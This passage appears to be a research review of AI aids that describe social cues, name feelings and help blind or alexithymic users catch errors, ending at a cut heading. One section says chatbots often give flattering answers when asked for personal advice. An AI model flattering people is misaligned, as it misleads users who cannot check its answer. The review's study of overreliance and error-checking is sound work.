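The test may overstate what a camera could do in an ordinary room. The software detected nods and head shakes from the movement of the researchers' headsets and worked out eye contact from the positions of their virtual heads, so it didn't have to find a face in poor light. The researchers were also acting, so their cues matched whether they were paying attention. A real colleague can look straight at a speaker while thinking about something else, or listen closely while looking down to take notes. The software could describe these cues accurately and the user could still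 misjudge whether the colleague was listening.

Several participants used the cues to steer the debate. One woman said that knowing when people agreed or disagreed let her ask them to say more, which gave her "a stronger position of leadership". A man said he could ask a question, get a nod and carry on, instead of waiting awkwardly for the other person to speak. The project manager facing a silent meeting could use a nod in the same way, without being told what the director was feeling.

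The benefit depended partly on how much a person could see. Ten of the 16 participants agreed that the cues were useful. The three who disagreed all had low vision, as did the four who found the cues distracting. One man with some sight trusted the movements he could see more than the cues. Another participant felt both controllers "just buzzing constantly" and concluded that everybody must be looking at her.

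Jung and colleagues suggest letting users choose small sets of cues for particular people. A presenter could ask for her boss's reactions but only signs of attention from everyone else. That would reduce distracting information, though she would have to decide in advance whose reactions mattered.

### SocialCue and EmojiFan

After their first interviews, Bossio Botero and colleagues discussed the design of a wearable aid with three more blind or low-vision people. These participants did not want constant narration. They also wanted to use the aid without drawing attention, and one thought that controlling it with hand gestures would look "glitchy" to other people.

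The resulting prototype, SocialCue, gives users three ways to control how much they hear. When they point their head at someone for three seconds, they hear one chosen fact, such as a name. They can also ask for a particular detail with a button, a finger pinch or their voice. If they keep facing the person, SocialCue adds more detail. It plays the answers in spatial sound.

This is a sensible response to the complaints about Expression and the Karlsruhe system, but Bossio Botero and colleagues have not yet tested whether it works. The prototype runs on a Meta Quest 3, a bulky virtual-reality headset, so it cannot be discreet until they move it to a smaller device. The other person might also feel stared at when the user faces them for three seconds.

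A blind person may also have trouble replying with facial expressions, a problem Miao, Luo and colleagues (2026) addressed in *EmojiFan*. They interviewed 10 young blind and low-vision adults in China, one of whom worried that their smile looked "stiff and unattractive". Participants also avoided pointing a phone at strangers' faces because it seemed rude.

EmojiFan combines a chest-worn camera with a hand-held electronic fan. The camera scans for other people's expressions, and motors in the fan's handle vibrate on the left, in the center or on the right to indicate a direction. A transparent display on the fan shows an animated emoji, which the software chooses based on preferences the user described beforehand. The fan looks like an ordinary party accessory, and the user can raise it to invite conversation or lower it to end one.

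Six blind and low-vision people tried EmojiFan with eight sighted partners at simulated parties. The emojis helped start conversations, and users took more initiative by raising and lowering the fan. When an emoji changed, the sighted partners often asked what it meant. An unclear emoji could therefore lead to a useful conversation that a confident label might have cut short.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the AI. An animated fan would attract attention at most parties, and Miao and colleagues did not compare it with one whose user picked the emojis. Users also couldn't check which emoji the fan was showing. If it showed a delighted face while a friend described a breakup, the user might learn of the mistake only from the friend's reaction. Participants thought the fan was too much for quieter settings and suggested something smaller, such as a pendant.

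### A guide that makes mistakes in company

Language models can answer questions instead of playing fixed cues. Collins, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Use of a Large Language Model-Powered Guide*, gave 16 blind and low-vision people a guide that described virtual parks and helped them get around. It appeared as a dog in one park and a robot in the other. Participants explored each park with the guide for 10 minutes, then gave a 15-minute tour to researchers posing as other visitors.

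When participants were alone, they treated the guide as a tool. When visitors were present, they gave it nicknames, encouraged the visitors to talk to it and used its appearance to excuse its mistakes, as someone might excuse a real dog for getting distracted. They also added to its descriptions, for example by inventing life stories for the characters in the park. Some asked it general knowledge questions, such as what a feature of the park was called.

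A joke about the dog can ease an awkward moment, and the guide gave the group something to talk about. But a joke doesn't correct the mistake, and other people may not realize the description was wrong. This would matter more in the project manager's meeting than in an imaginary park, because if her aid named the wrong person as the one who objected, joking about it would leave her with a false belief about a colleague.

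The setting probably encouraged the playfulness. Participants always explored a park before giving the tour, so they knew the guide better by then. Someone giving a tour is also expected to entertain. A user might be less forgiving if the aid made the same mistake in front of an employer.

### What current products offer

Ordinary smart glasses now include the camera and microphone that researchers once had to assemble themselves. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) describes hands-free features that let blind people hear about their surroundings, and a toolkit that other companies can use to build apps for the glasses. Developers can therefore offer a social perception aid without making their own glasses.

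One such product is Aleye, a wristband from Hapware. *Be My Eyes to Huawei Smartphones*, an episode of the assistive technology show Double Tap, explains that the wristband converts up to 27 cues from Meta's glasses into vibrations, including smiles, waves and a raised middle finger. According to Engadget's *This haptic wristband pairs with Meta smart glasses to decode facial expressions*, users choose which cues they want and practice the patterns in an app. They can also have the cues spoken, but this can distract them during a conversation.

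Early users learned several vibration patterns within minutes. But recognizing a pattern during practice is easier than noticing it in the middle of an argument, and four of the 16 people in the virtual-reality test had trouble remembering what just three cues meant. Offering more cues also doesn't make them accurate. A middle finger is rare in most people's conversations, so even a good detector could be wrong most of the times it reported one, for the same reason that most anger alerts would be false.

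Other organizations are trying to meet the same need. University of Maryland's *A UMD-Cornell AI Project Could Make Non-Verbal Cues More Accessible* describes plans for a wearable that would signal nods, glances and gestures. Envision's *Blind TikTok Brings Attention To Facial Expressions Understanding*, a blog post from a company that sells camera glasses to blind people, presents assistive technology as a way to help them understand facial expressions. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and the post doesn't measure whether users have better conversations. Makers of any camera product also have to deal with the consent of the people it films.

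### AI as a mirror

A blind person can also point the camera at themselves. Before the meeting, the project manager could send a chatbot a photograph and ask whether her collar is straight and whether there is toothpaste on her chin. Otherwise she would have to ask a sighted person, and she may live alone or not want to ask a colleague.

Whether the project manager looks professional, unlike whether she has toothpaste on her chin, depends on who is judging and what they expect. A chatbot's answer will reflect the tastes of the people who wrote its training data or rated its replies. The answer may also be flattering, as chatbots' answers often are when people ask for personal advice. A sighted person who is told that their haircut looks wonderful can look in the mirror and disagree, but she would have to trust the answer or get a second opinion.

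The same limits apply if she uses the chatbot to practice a smile. Current models recognize most happy faces in photographs, so one could probably tell her whether her expression looks like a smile. It is harder to judge whether a particular colleague would find the smile stiff. Anam and colleagues' annotators noticed that people blind from birth made less pronounced expressions than people who had lost their sight later, but the study recorded only six visually impaired people, so this may have been chance. If the difference is real, software trained mostly on sighted people's faces could tell a blind user that she looks blank when her friends can see that she is pleased.

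Some devices go further and perform the expected expression for the user. Wieland and colleagues describe glasses by Qiu and colleagues that display artificial eyes. When a sighted person looks at the wearer, the artificial eyes look back for about a second, then look away for about four. A wristband tells the wearer when someone is looking. The device improved how people rated their conversations, but it did so by imitating attention, and the artificial eyes would return a glance even if the wearer had stopped listening.

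None of the studies described here followed users for months, so they can't show whether using AI as a mirror makes people more confident or more anxious about their looks. A user who asks an AI to list their flaws is likely to get a list, even if nobody else would notice those flaws.

### When users would rather not know

Some people are happy to miss the cues that these aids provide. One woman in Jung and colleagues' study said her family tells her that people stare at her on the bus. She didn't want a device to tell her too, because that would make her self-conscious, and she found it "kind of freeing to not know". Another participant became so worried about how he looked to others that he forgot what the cues meant.

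Wieland and colleagues found similarly mixed feelings when they interviewed 17 people with visual impairments about eye contact. One woman always turned her face toward whoever was speaking, even though it didn't help her see them, and found this "super exhausting". A man had attended a school for the blind, where people communicated well without eye contact, and he wondered whether eye contact was for his benefit or the other person's. Another woman said eye contact mattered to sighted people but not to those who can't see well.

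Wieland and colleagues argue that gaze devices can add to this work. A blind person who gets a signal at every glance has to notice it, decide what it means and respond in the expected way, while the sighted people carry on as before. The device may also strengthen the expectation that attentive people make eye contact. Autistic people raise the same objection to aids that teach masking. Most of the 17 interviewees came through social media, nearly all had some remaining sight and 12 had been visually impaired from birth, so other blind people may feel differently.

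A simpler solution to some of these problems is to say the person's name. One interviewee preferred phone conferences because people have to use names on them. In the Karlsruhe test, the sighted people asked their questions without naming anyone, which is partly why users needed a camera and a belt to learn who should answer. If the project manager's colleagues agreed to say a name before each question and to say "yes" instead of nodding, she would need fewer cues from her earpiece, and nobody would have to wear a camera.

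Saying a name doesn't work everywhere. A woman who had begun to lose her sight at 12 told Wieland and colleagues that she had no way to let an interested stranger know she knew they were looking at her. Another, who began losing her sight at 20, missed eye contact and wished she could use it again.

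## Can a system tell people with alexithymia what they feel?

Nobody has shown that a system can tell people with alexithymia what they feel. A wearable can show them when their body is aroused, and a language model can suggest words that others often use in a similar situation. But there is almost no direct evidence on whether those suggestions are accurate for this group or help them. Experiments with other people also give reason for caution, because a device's feedback about someone's feelings can change what that person reports feeling.

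### When the reference label is in doubt

Testers normally score a system that names feelings by comparing its answer with what the person says they feel. Self-report is the gold standard in this field, according to *Current Challenges of Using Wearable Devices for Online Emotion Sensing* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022). But it requires people to be aware of their emotions and reflect on them accurately, and people with alexithymia may have trouble with both.

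Suppose the wristband app tells the woman waiting for the family dinner that she is anxious. If she answers "I don't know", the tester can't score the app's answer. If she says she feels fine, the app may be wrong or she may not have noticed her anxiety. Even her agreement is weak evidence, since she may have got the idea from the app. The tester could ask her sister, but the sister would judge from the woman's face and behavior, which are only loosely linked to feelings.

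Part of the difficulty may lie in interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. *Alexithymia Is Associated With a Multidomain, Multidimensional Failure of Interoception* describes three experiments. In one, people with strong alexithymic traits relied on outside information when judging their own breathing, while people with weak traits relied on internal sensations. In the other two, those with stronger traits were less accurate about muscular effort and taste. Autistic traits did not show the same pattern. Other work, summarized in *The Specificity of the Link Between Alexithymia, Interoception, and Imitation*, links alexithymia to trouble recognizing hunger and fatigue. However, scores on the usual heartbeat-counting task are not reliably related to alexithymia.

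If this account is right, a sensor could give these users information they lack.

### What a wristband can measure

Most wrist devices estimate the pulse by using light to track changes in blood volume under the skin. Some also measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Both signals track arousal (how activated the body is) but are poor indicators of whether the feeling is pleasant. Fear and excitement can both bring a fast pulse and damp palms. So can climbing stairs or drinking coffee. Jiang and colleagues note that combining several kinds of signal improves detection, but most devices they compared could measure only a few.

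The readings themselves can be wrong. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) analyzed reviews by smartwatch owners who had noticed a problem with their data. About a third described readings that were too high, and 28% described readings that were too low. One watch counted steps while its owner stirred oatmeal. Owners spotted errors when a reading was impossible, contradicted another device, or contradicted how they felt. Some, for example, had anxiety but kept getting very positive stress scores. Alexithymia mainly weakens the third check, so the woman could still use the first two, and she can count her own pulse.

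In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 30 adults a sensor ring and a chatbot that could use the ring's data. Software compared each person's daily sleep, heart rate and activity with their own average, and a language model turned the differences into a cautious description for the chatbot to use. Another 30 adults used a chatbot whose memory contained only past conversations.

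Over four weeks, reported stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the ring group started with slightly higher stress, which may explain part of its larger fall. More people in the ring group praised the chatbot's personalization.

Shimgekar and colleagues told the chatbot to give priority to the user's own account when it differed from the data. This rule is sensible for people who can describe their feelings. Each session began with a written reflection on a stressful event, followed by ratings of how pleasant, tense and in control the person felt, and alexithymia makes such judgments difficult. The study also excluded people who reported a clinical mental health diagnosis. It therefore leaves open what a chatbot should do when the ring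 records a restless night and a fast pulse, but the user can't say how they feel.

### Which word would the person have chosen?

A language model works from the user's description instead. The woman could type that her heart is racing, her relatives arrive in an hour and last year's dinner ended in an argument. The model could then suggest "dread".

An early result made this look easy. In *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. The test has 20 short scenes, and for each one the test-taker describes how they and another character would feel. ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 in January 2023 and 98 in February, while in a French sample of 750 people, men averaged about 56 and women about 59. Two psychologists rated how well its answers fitted the scenes and gave them an average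 of 9.76 out of 10.

The test doesn't show that ChatGPT could identify a particular user's feelings. Its scoring gives few points for a bodily sensation, more for a single emotion, and the most for blends of emotion that differ between the two characters. A complex answer therefore scores higher than a simple one, even if a real person in that scene would only have felt tired. Because ChatGPT had no feelings of its own to report, the researchers also replaced "you" with "human", so its answers described an imaginary person.

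In one scene, a doctor calls to say that the main character's mother has died. ChatGPT suggested shock, sadness and grief, which are good guesses for people in general. But a daughter who had nursed her mother through years of pain might mostly feel relief. ChatGPT could not identify that relief unless she reported it, which a user with alexithymia may be unable to do.

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a system can tell people what they feel, because they compared models' words for feelings with the writers' own. They collected nearly 33,700 Reddit posts in which people had named their feelings, hid the emotion words, and asked 14 language models to fill them in. GPT-4o produced the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when given four similar posts with the answers included.

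Exact matching counts "scared" and "afraid" as different answers, so Shu and colleagues also compared the words' associations with eight basic emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. GPT-4o matched the whole set of associations 39% of the time, or 44% with the four examples. In a sample of 1,000 posts, it did no better with full posts averaging 1,353 words than with extracts averaging 353.

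The models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", while the writers more often used words like "scared", "sad" and "tired". The models also tended to weaken strong feelings, for example by choosing "angry" where the writer had put "furious". That would be a drawback for someone hoping to learn finer distinctions between feelings from a chatbot.

Shu and colleagues then showed three emotion experts 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer had clearly differed, without revealing who had chosen which word. Most of the experts preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. They found both suitable in five, and in the remaining 22 all three experts gave different answers. Agreement among them was low (kappa of 0.21). The experts had only the text, and they often preferred GPT-4o's word because it was more specific or fitted a textbook definition better. A word can meet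 these criteria without describing what the writer felt, so the experts' preferences don't show that GPT-4o ever identified the writers' feelings better than the writers did.

GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones may score higher on these posts. That would still be little evidence that a model can tell people with alexithymia what they feel, because the collection includes only posts whose writers had already found a word for the feeling.

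### What happens when a device tells people how they feel

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins had male students look at photographs of semi-nude women while listening to sounds that they believed were their own heartbeat but that he controlled. The students gave higher ratings to the photographs that seemed to change their heart rate. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972) summarizes his claim that believing one's heartbeat is changing is enough to affect behavior, whatever the heart is actually doing.

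Later results were mixed. Valins and a colleague had also used false heartbeats to persuade people that they were not afraid of snakes. A partial replication, *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior*, found no significant differences in fear between its groups. *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people who heard a falsely fast heartbeat while resting rated neutral faces as more emotionally intense. The effect was negligible when they were exercising and had an obvious reason for a fast pulse. If that holds outside the laboratory, an app might mislead the woman less by mentioning the coffee and the stairs before anxiety.

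Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, studied the same question using an algorithm instead of a heartbeat. They gave 64 people feedback from a skin-conductance sensor. The system described the signal to some as a measure of being "alert and engaged" and to others as a measure of being "stressed", while a third group saw it without a description. These descriptions significantly changed how people judged their own emotions. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed it had hidden information about their feelings.

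In a survey of 188 people by the same team, many respondents expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their emotional experience objectively. *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (Hollis, 2018) reports that respondents wanted these trackers mainly to understand themselves, whereas they wanted health and productivity trackers mainly to reach goals. Someone who buys a device for self-understanding has more reason to believe its readings.

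People don't always defer to a system's account of their emotions. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), one group saw an automatic analysis of the emotions in their own online messages. Of this group, 58.3% appreciated the analysis, but others found that it didn't match their feelings, and some disregarded it. They could disregard it because they had a feeling to compare it with. Participants may also have begun to state their emotions more directly in response to the analysis. If so, the software was changing the text it would analyze next.

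### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have repeated the Valins or Hollis experiments with people chosen for high alexithymia and then asked them what they felt. In the closest attempt, Ikarashi, Otsuru and colleagues (*Influence of alexithymia severity in the healthy population*, 2025) studied 42 healthy students. Each student wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a red light pulsing on a virtual hand, supposedly in time with their heart. The light stayed at 60 beats a minute for a third of them and sped up to 90 or 120 for the others.

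The researchers measured the students' real heart activity through a type of heart rate variability that falls when the body's calming nerves are less active. They did not measure what emotions the students felt. Overall, the false heartbeat had no significant effect. Among the 14 students whose light sped up to 120, those who scored higher on "externally oriented thinking", one of three parts of the alexithymia questionnaire, had a larger drop in variability as it sped up (correlation −0.69, p = 0.006).

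This was one of 27 correlations across three groups, three parts of the questionnaire and three periods. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one result this strong would occur about 15% of the time. The two parts of the questionnaire that measure difficulty identifying and describing feelings showed no significant correlation in any group. Ikarashi and colleagues suggest that people with higher alexithymia may be especially susceptible to false feedback, but their results only weakly support this.

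Someone who relies on outside information to judge their own breathing might readily accept a device's label, but someone who pays little attention to feelings might dismiss it. Researchers could test these possibilities by repeating the Hollis experiment with high and low scorers on the alexithymia questionnaire, matched for anxiety.

There also seems to be no published trial of an AI aid that names feelings for people with alexithymia. *The body as a (muffled) sound box for emotion*, a thesis chapter, reports that alexithymia has no gold-standard treatment and that existing programs have had modest effects at best, so treatment offers no firm benchmark for such an aid. One of the chapter's authors was working on a smartwatch app that would combine body measurements with techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. The app would train people to notice sensations and emotions rather than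 name the feelings for them.

### A button for putting feelings into words

Some potential users want this kind of help. At the start of the design session run by Zohar and colleagues, the five autistic men described an imaginary button they would like to add to their lives. One wished for "a button that would allow me to put my feelings into words", because he often felt something and didn't know how to explain it. He wanted a second button to ease an unpleasant sensation. Another participant mentioned alexithymia by name.

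The first wish came from one man answering an icebreaker, so it doesn't show how many people want such a tool, but it does help separate two problems. Someone who feels something distinct but lacks the word for it may recognize the right one in a list, much as people recognize a name they couldn't recall. Someone who can't tell whether they have a feeling at all, or only a fast pulse, may find every word equally plausible. The man's description sounds closer to the first problem, which a language model has a better chance of helping with.

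A third participant suggested that the robot infer his mood from the music he played instead of asking him. Zohar and colleagues take this idea seriously because a system that opens by asking "How are you feeling?" excludes people who can't answer. But people play sad songs when they are happy, and a partner may have picked the playlist. Music could give the robot a reason to ask a more specific question, but it can't replace the missing reference label, since the user would be no better able to confirm the robot's guess.

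### First-person authority

People are usually presumed to be right when they say what is on their own minds. We wouldn't normally ask a friend for evidence that she is disappointed, though we might if she said her brother was. Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority, and Donald Davidson discussed it in a 1984 essay of that name. The presumption can fail, as when someone realizes that they have been angry for weeks without noticing.

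First-person authority over feelings usually combines reliability and standing. People are reliable because they are normally well placed to know what they feel, and they have standing because the feelings, and the decisions that follow from them, are theirs. Alexithymia weakens a person's reliability, but it doesn't remove their standing or make a device reliable. The woman's difficulty in identifying her feelings doesn't make an app any better at inferring them from her pulse and what people typically feel before family dinners.

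A husband may notice that his wife is angry before she does, and an aid with a year of data might also detect it first. Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) describes a person who knows of her anger at a dead parent only by interpreting evidence about herself, as an observer would. She may be right, but she cannot yet express the anger as her own. An accurate aid could leave its user in the same position. Knowing about her anger in this way may still be useful, for instance if it stops her from sending a furious email, but it is different from coming to recognize the feeling.

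In *Mirror Ritual*, Rajcic and McCormack (2020) built a device that leaves users to decide what they feel. A camera hidden behind a mirror classifies the viewer's expression, and a language model uses the resulting emotion word to start a short poem, which appears on the glass. They did not expect the classification to be accurate and meant the poem to prompt reflection. They argue that only the person feeling an emotion can judge whether a system has understood it, and that a machine has "no more authority to prescribe your emotional state than another person would".

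The argument is persuasive for people who can make that judgment, but it leaves the final check to the users who may find it hardest. Offering a word may also change what the user feels. Rajcic and McCormack cite preliminary evidence that bringing an emotion concept to mind can lead people to feel that emotion when they otherwise wouldn't have. They welcome this effect because they want to widen the range of emotions people can experience. But an aid meant to report what someone already feels could instead cause the feeling it names.

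The way an aid words its suggestion therefore matters. A verdict for the woman before dinner might read, "Your heart rate is 110. You are anxious about seeing your family." A reply that offers candidate words could use the same reading (both examples are invented):

> Your heart rate is 110, which is high for you at this time of day. The coffee and the stairs could explain that on their own. Before a family dinner, some people feel dread, some feel excited, and some feel both. Does either word fit, or neither? If you sit down for ten minutes and your pulse settles, the stairs are the more likely cause.

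The second reply lets her reject both words and gives her something to check without looking inward. The check is imperfect, because nerves can also settle in ten minutes and the effects of coffee can last for hours. The list also limits what she is likely to consider. If she is grieving for a relative who will not be at the table, neither word will help her, and she may pick "dread" because it is on the list.

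Some users will also find a list tiring, or will have asked because they wanted one answer. An aid could reasonably give a single word when the user has described the feeling clearly and lacks only the name for it. When the user can't say whether any word fits, the aid should report her pulse and leave the feeling unnamed.

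## How can users catch errors they cannot perceive?

Users can catch an aid's errors only by comparing its output with something else, such as a tone of voice, what they already know, or the other person's answer to a question. Blind people miss many errors even when they are looking for them. In one test, they caught about half of an app's mistakes about groceries they were holding, and they felt sure the app was right in most of the cases they missed. Facial expressions are harder to check because they last only seconds, and so are intentions because nobody can see them.

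Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A user who rejected everything would avoid overreliance but get no help, so a good study measures whether users accept correct outputs as well as whether they reject wrong ones.

### Explaining away a wrong caption

In an early study, *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) asked six blind people to go through 14 tweets with captioned photographs. Microsoft software wrote most of the captions. Four captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants about errors, and some captions began with phrases such as "I'm not really confident", but participants still believed many of the wrong ones.

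In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that America's best days were over. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman reasoned that an older skateboarder would fit the message. She had said she only half trusted the captions and checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, yet she would probably have shared this one. Another tweet, which asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people, included a picture of two statues of David. The software captioned it as a person with a tennis racket and a neutral face, and one participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay.

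Such explanations are probably even easier to invent in social situations. If the project manager's earpiece reports a smile just after she announces the delay, she might decide that the director is being kind, had expected worse news, or is amused by someone else. Each explanation makes sense, so she may never suspect a camera error.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more skeptical. In an online experiment, 100 blind or visually impaired people went through ten captioned tweets. Some captions gave the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's..."), and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but..."). When a caption didn't fit its tweet, people who heard the chance of error trusted it less, rating it 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the other wording. Percentages and ordinary words worked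 about equally well.

The effect was small and depended on whether the caption fitted the tweet, not whether it was right. Hearing the chance of error made well-fitting captions seem slightly more helpful, although at least two of the four were wrong. One, for a tweet about wildlife photography, described a pair of otters as a swimming bear. Such warnings encourage people to judge by plausibility, which won't help when an aid mistakes a polite smile for a pleased one.

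### How many errors do people catch?

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), twelve blind or low-vision people used a recognition app at home on 15 grocery items, going through the set twice. The app named the right item 76% of the time, and participants noticed an average of 49% of the wrong answers. Their confidence was almost no help in detecting the rest, because they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases when they accepted a wrong answer, compared with 90% when they accepted a right one.

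Going through the items again made no real difference to how many errors participants caught (51% the first time and 46% the second), though they decided faster. Although participants missed about half the errors, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, perhaps because people remember only the errors they notice. Items that feel alike, such as cans of Coke and Diet Coke, caused particular trouble.

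The figure of one half is rough, because it comes from only 12 people with about seven errors each. But catching errors was easier in some ways than it would be in a meeting, because participants could hold each object and had heard a list of the 15 possible answers.

Users may also blame themselves for a system's mistakes. The six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) often attributed errors to their own lighting or camera position, which one described as "garbage in, garbage out". They may sometimes be right, because a badly framed photograph does make recognition less accurate. But users often can't tell whether the photograph or the system caused an error, and someone who always blames the photograph won't learn what the system gets wrong. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is. A user of a social perception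 aid might blame herself for misjudging a colleague as well as for aiming the camera badly.

### The checks people already use

Blind people have developed many ways to check AI descriptions. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who regularly used apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. Most of the interviewees' examples involved objects and documents, and some of their methods work much less well for checking descriptions of people.

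One method was to use another sense. A participant could tell canned corn from canned beans by shaking the can, and another recognized a lavender shirt by its material when the app called it light blue. In a meeting, the project manager might doubt a reported smile if the director's voice sounds tense, but if the director is silent, she has nothing to compare the report with.

Participants also relied on context. One worked out that "Heetos" meant Cheetos, and another knew that a familiar bar didn't sell the tequilas Be My AI had listed. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) knew the subject well enough to catch a measurement error without any warning from the system. Someone who knows that their director never smiles in meetings could also question a reported smile. This works best with familiar people, so it gives little protection with strangers.

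Taking several photographs to check an aid's answer is less useful for faces than for objects. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer "bottle" if it came up three times. Unlike a bottle, a face can change between photographs, so if the aid reports a smile and then a neutral face, both reports may be right. Another participant checked descriptions of cans against their barcodes, but a face has no such code to check against.

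A second app can show that something is wrong without showing what. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room and got a clock from one app and a hat from another, which did not settle what was there. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) also compared AI tools to check descriptions, and the paper suggests that systems could do this in the background. To compare two readings of a coworker's expression, an aid would have to send both models the same frame, and it would have to keep that image if the user wanted to check later.

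When something was important, many people asked a sighted person. A sighted colleague could tell the project manager whether the director smiled, if they were looking at the time. The colleague could offer only another interpretation of what the smile meant, though perhaps a better informed one.

None of these checks can confirm a private intention. The analyst can reread his supervisor's email and show it to three chatbots and a friend, but they will all be working from the same few words. The supervisor's explanation or later behavior would be better evidence.

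Alharbi and colleagues' participants advised beginners to learn an app's strengths and weaknesses by trying it where a wrong answer would do no harm. A blind user could follow this advice by testing an aid over dinner with a sister who was willing to say afterwards what she had been feeling. The result would apply mainly to the sister's face, but it would at least show the user what the aid's mistakes are like.

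### Comparing nine descriptions

Comparing apps by hand is slow, so Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a system to do it automatically (*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, 2025). It generated three descriptions of the same picture with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model divided the nine descriptions into separate claims, grouped those about the same detail, and merged them into one text that included the conflicting versions. A shorter summary listed where the descriptions agreed, where they disagreed, and which details came from only one model.

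Fifteen blind or low-vision people tested the system on nine pictures chosen to be difficult, including a map, a medicine bottle and a blurry screen. Each person was given three pictures with a single description, three with a plain list of nine descriptions, and three with the merged text and summary. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

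| Claims that participants flagged | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative, correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged text and summary as with one description (118 compared with 24). These counts include opinions and claims flagged by mistake. The number of false claims they flagged rose ninefold, from 7 to 63.

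Neither figure means that a user is that much more likely to catch a given error. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so probably more errors to find. Chen and colleagues did not report how many false claims each version contained, so the share that participants caught cannot be calculated.

Participants became somewhat more wary of correct claims, wrongly flagging 13 when given the merged text and summary, compared with 5 when given one description. For example, one participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. But correct flags increased faster, so mistaken flags fell from 22% of the total (5 of 23) to 12.5% (13 of 104), leaving out opinions and irrelevant comments. Participants were therefore not simply doubting everything, though the share of correct claims they doubted cannot be calculated without a count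 of those claims.

It is also unclear whether the large fall in the reliability rating was justified. Low trust may have been appropriate for these difficult pictures, but the same format might make people too suspicious of accurate descriptions of easy ones. A test with both kinds of picture could settle this.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. This is encouraging because checks that reduce overreliance can be unpopular. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which crowdworkers gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

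Chen and colleagues tried the system on pictures of people, but GPT-4o refused to describe them and the other two models gave vague answers, so there was little to compare. The user test included no such pictures. Even if the models described people in more detail, the project manager couldn't spend four minutes studying a summary of one expression during the meeting.

### When models agree and are wrong

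Participants flagged 118 claims in the merged text and summary, 112 of them by noticing inconsistencies. This method fails when every model makes the same mistake.

Suppose three models each misread 20% of expressions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share a weakness, such as trouble with poor light, all three could be wrong in up to 20% of cases.

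A user who compares answers from several models needs to know how often a unanimous answer is wrong. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the director is smiling, with 80% accuracy. If their errors were independent, they would all be right in 51.2% of cases and all wrong in 0.8%, so about 1.5% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. If they always made the same errors, they would always agree, and 20% of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

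The models probably share some of their errors but not all. Suppose poor light misleads all three models in 10% of cases and their other errors are independent, with each model still wrong 20% of the time overall. About 14% of unanimous answers would then be wrong, roughly nine times as many as a user who assumed independence would expect.

Models share many errors on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

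*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company agree more often on wrong answers, so a second model from the same company is a weaker check than one from another company. More accurate models were also more likely to share errors. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but agreement between them may be less useful for catching the mistakes that remain.

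There is less evidence on faces. In AIMultiple's small test, twelve models nearly always called one "angry" face sad. Unless the picture was mislabeled, asking more of the models would only have made a user surer of the wrong answer. Emotion models also learn from similar labels, so if most raters would see a colleague's resting face as angry, several models may agree that she is angry when she is only listening.

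Before offering a second model as a check, developers could measure how often the two models make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the cases where at least one of them is wrong. The same measure would work on a set of faces, with people's own reports as the reference labels where possible.

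### Stated confidence

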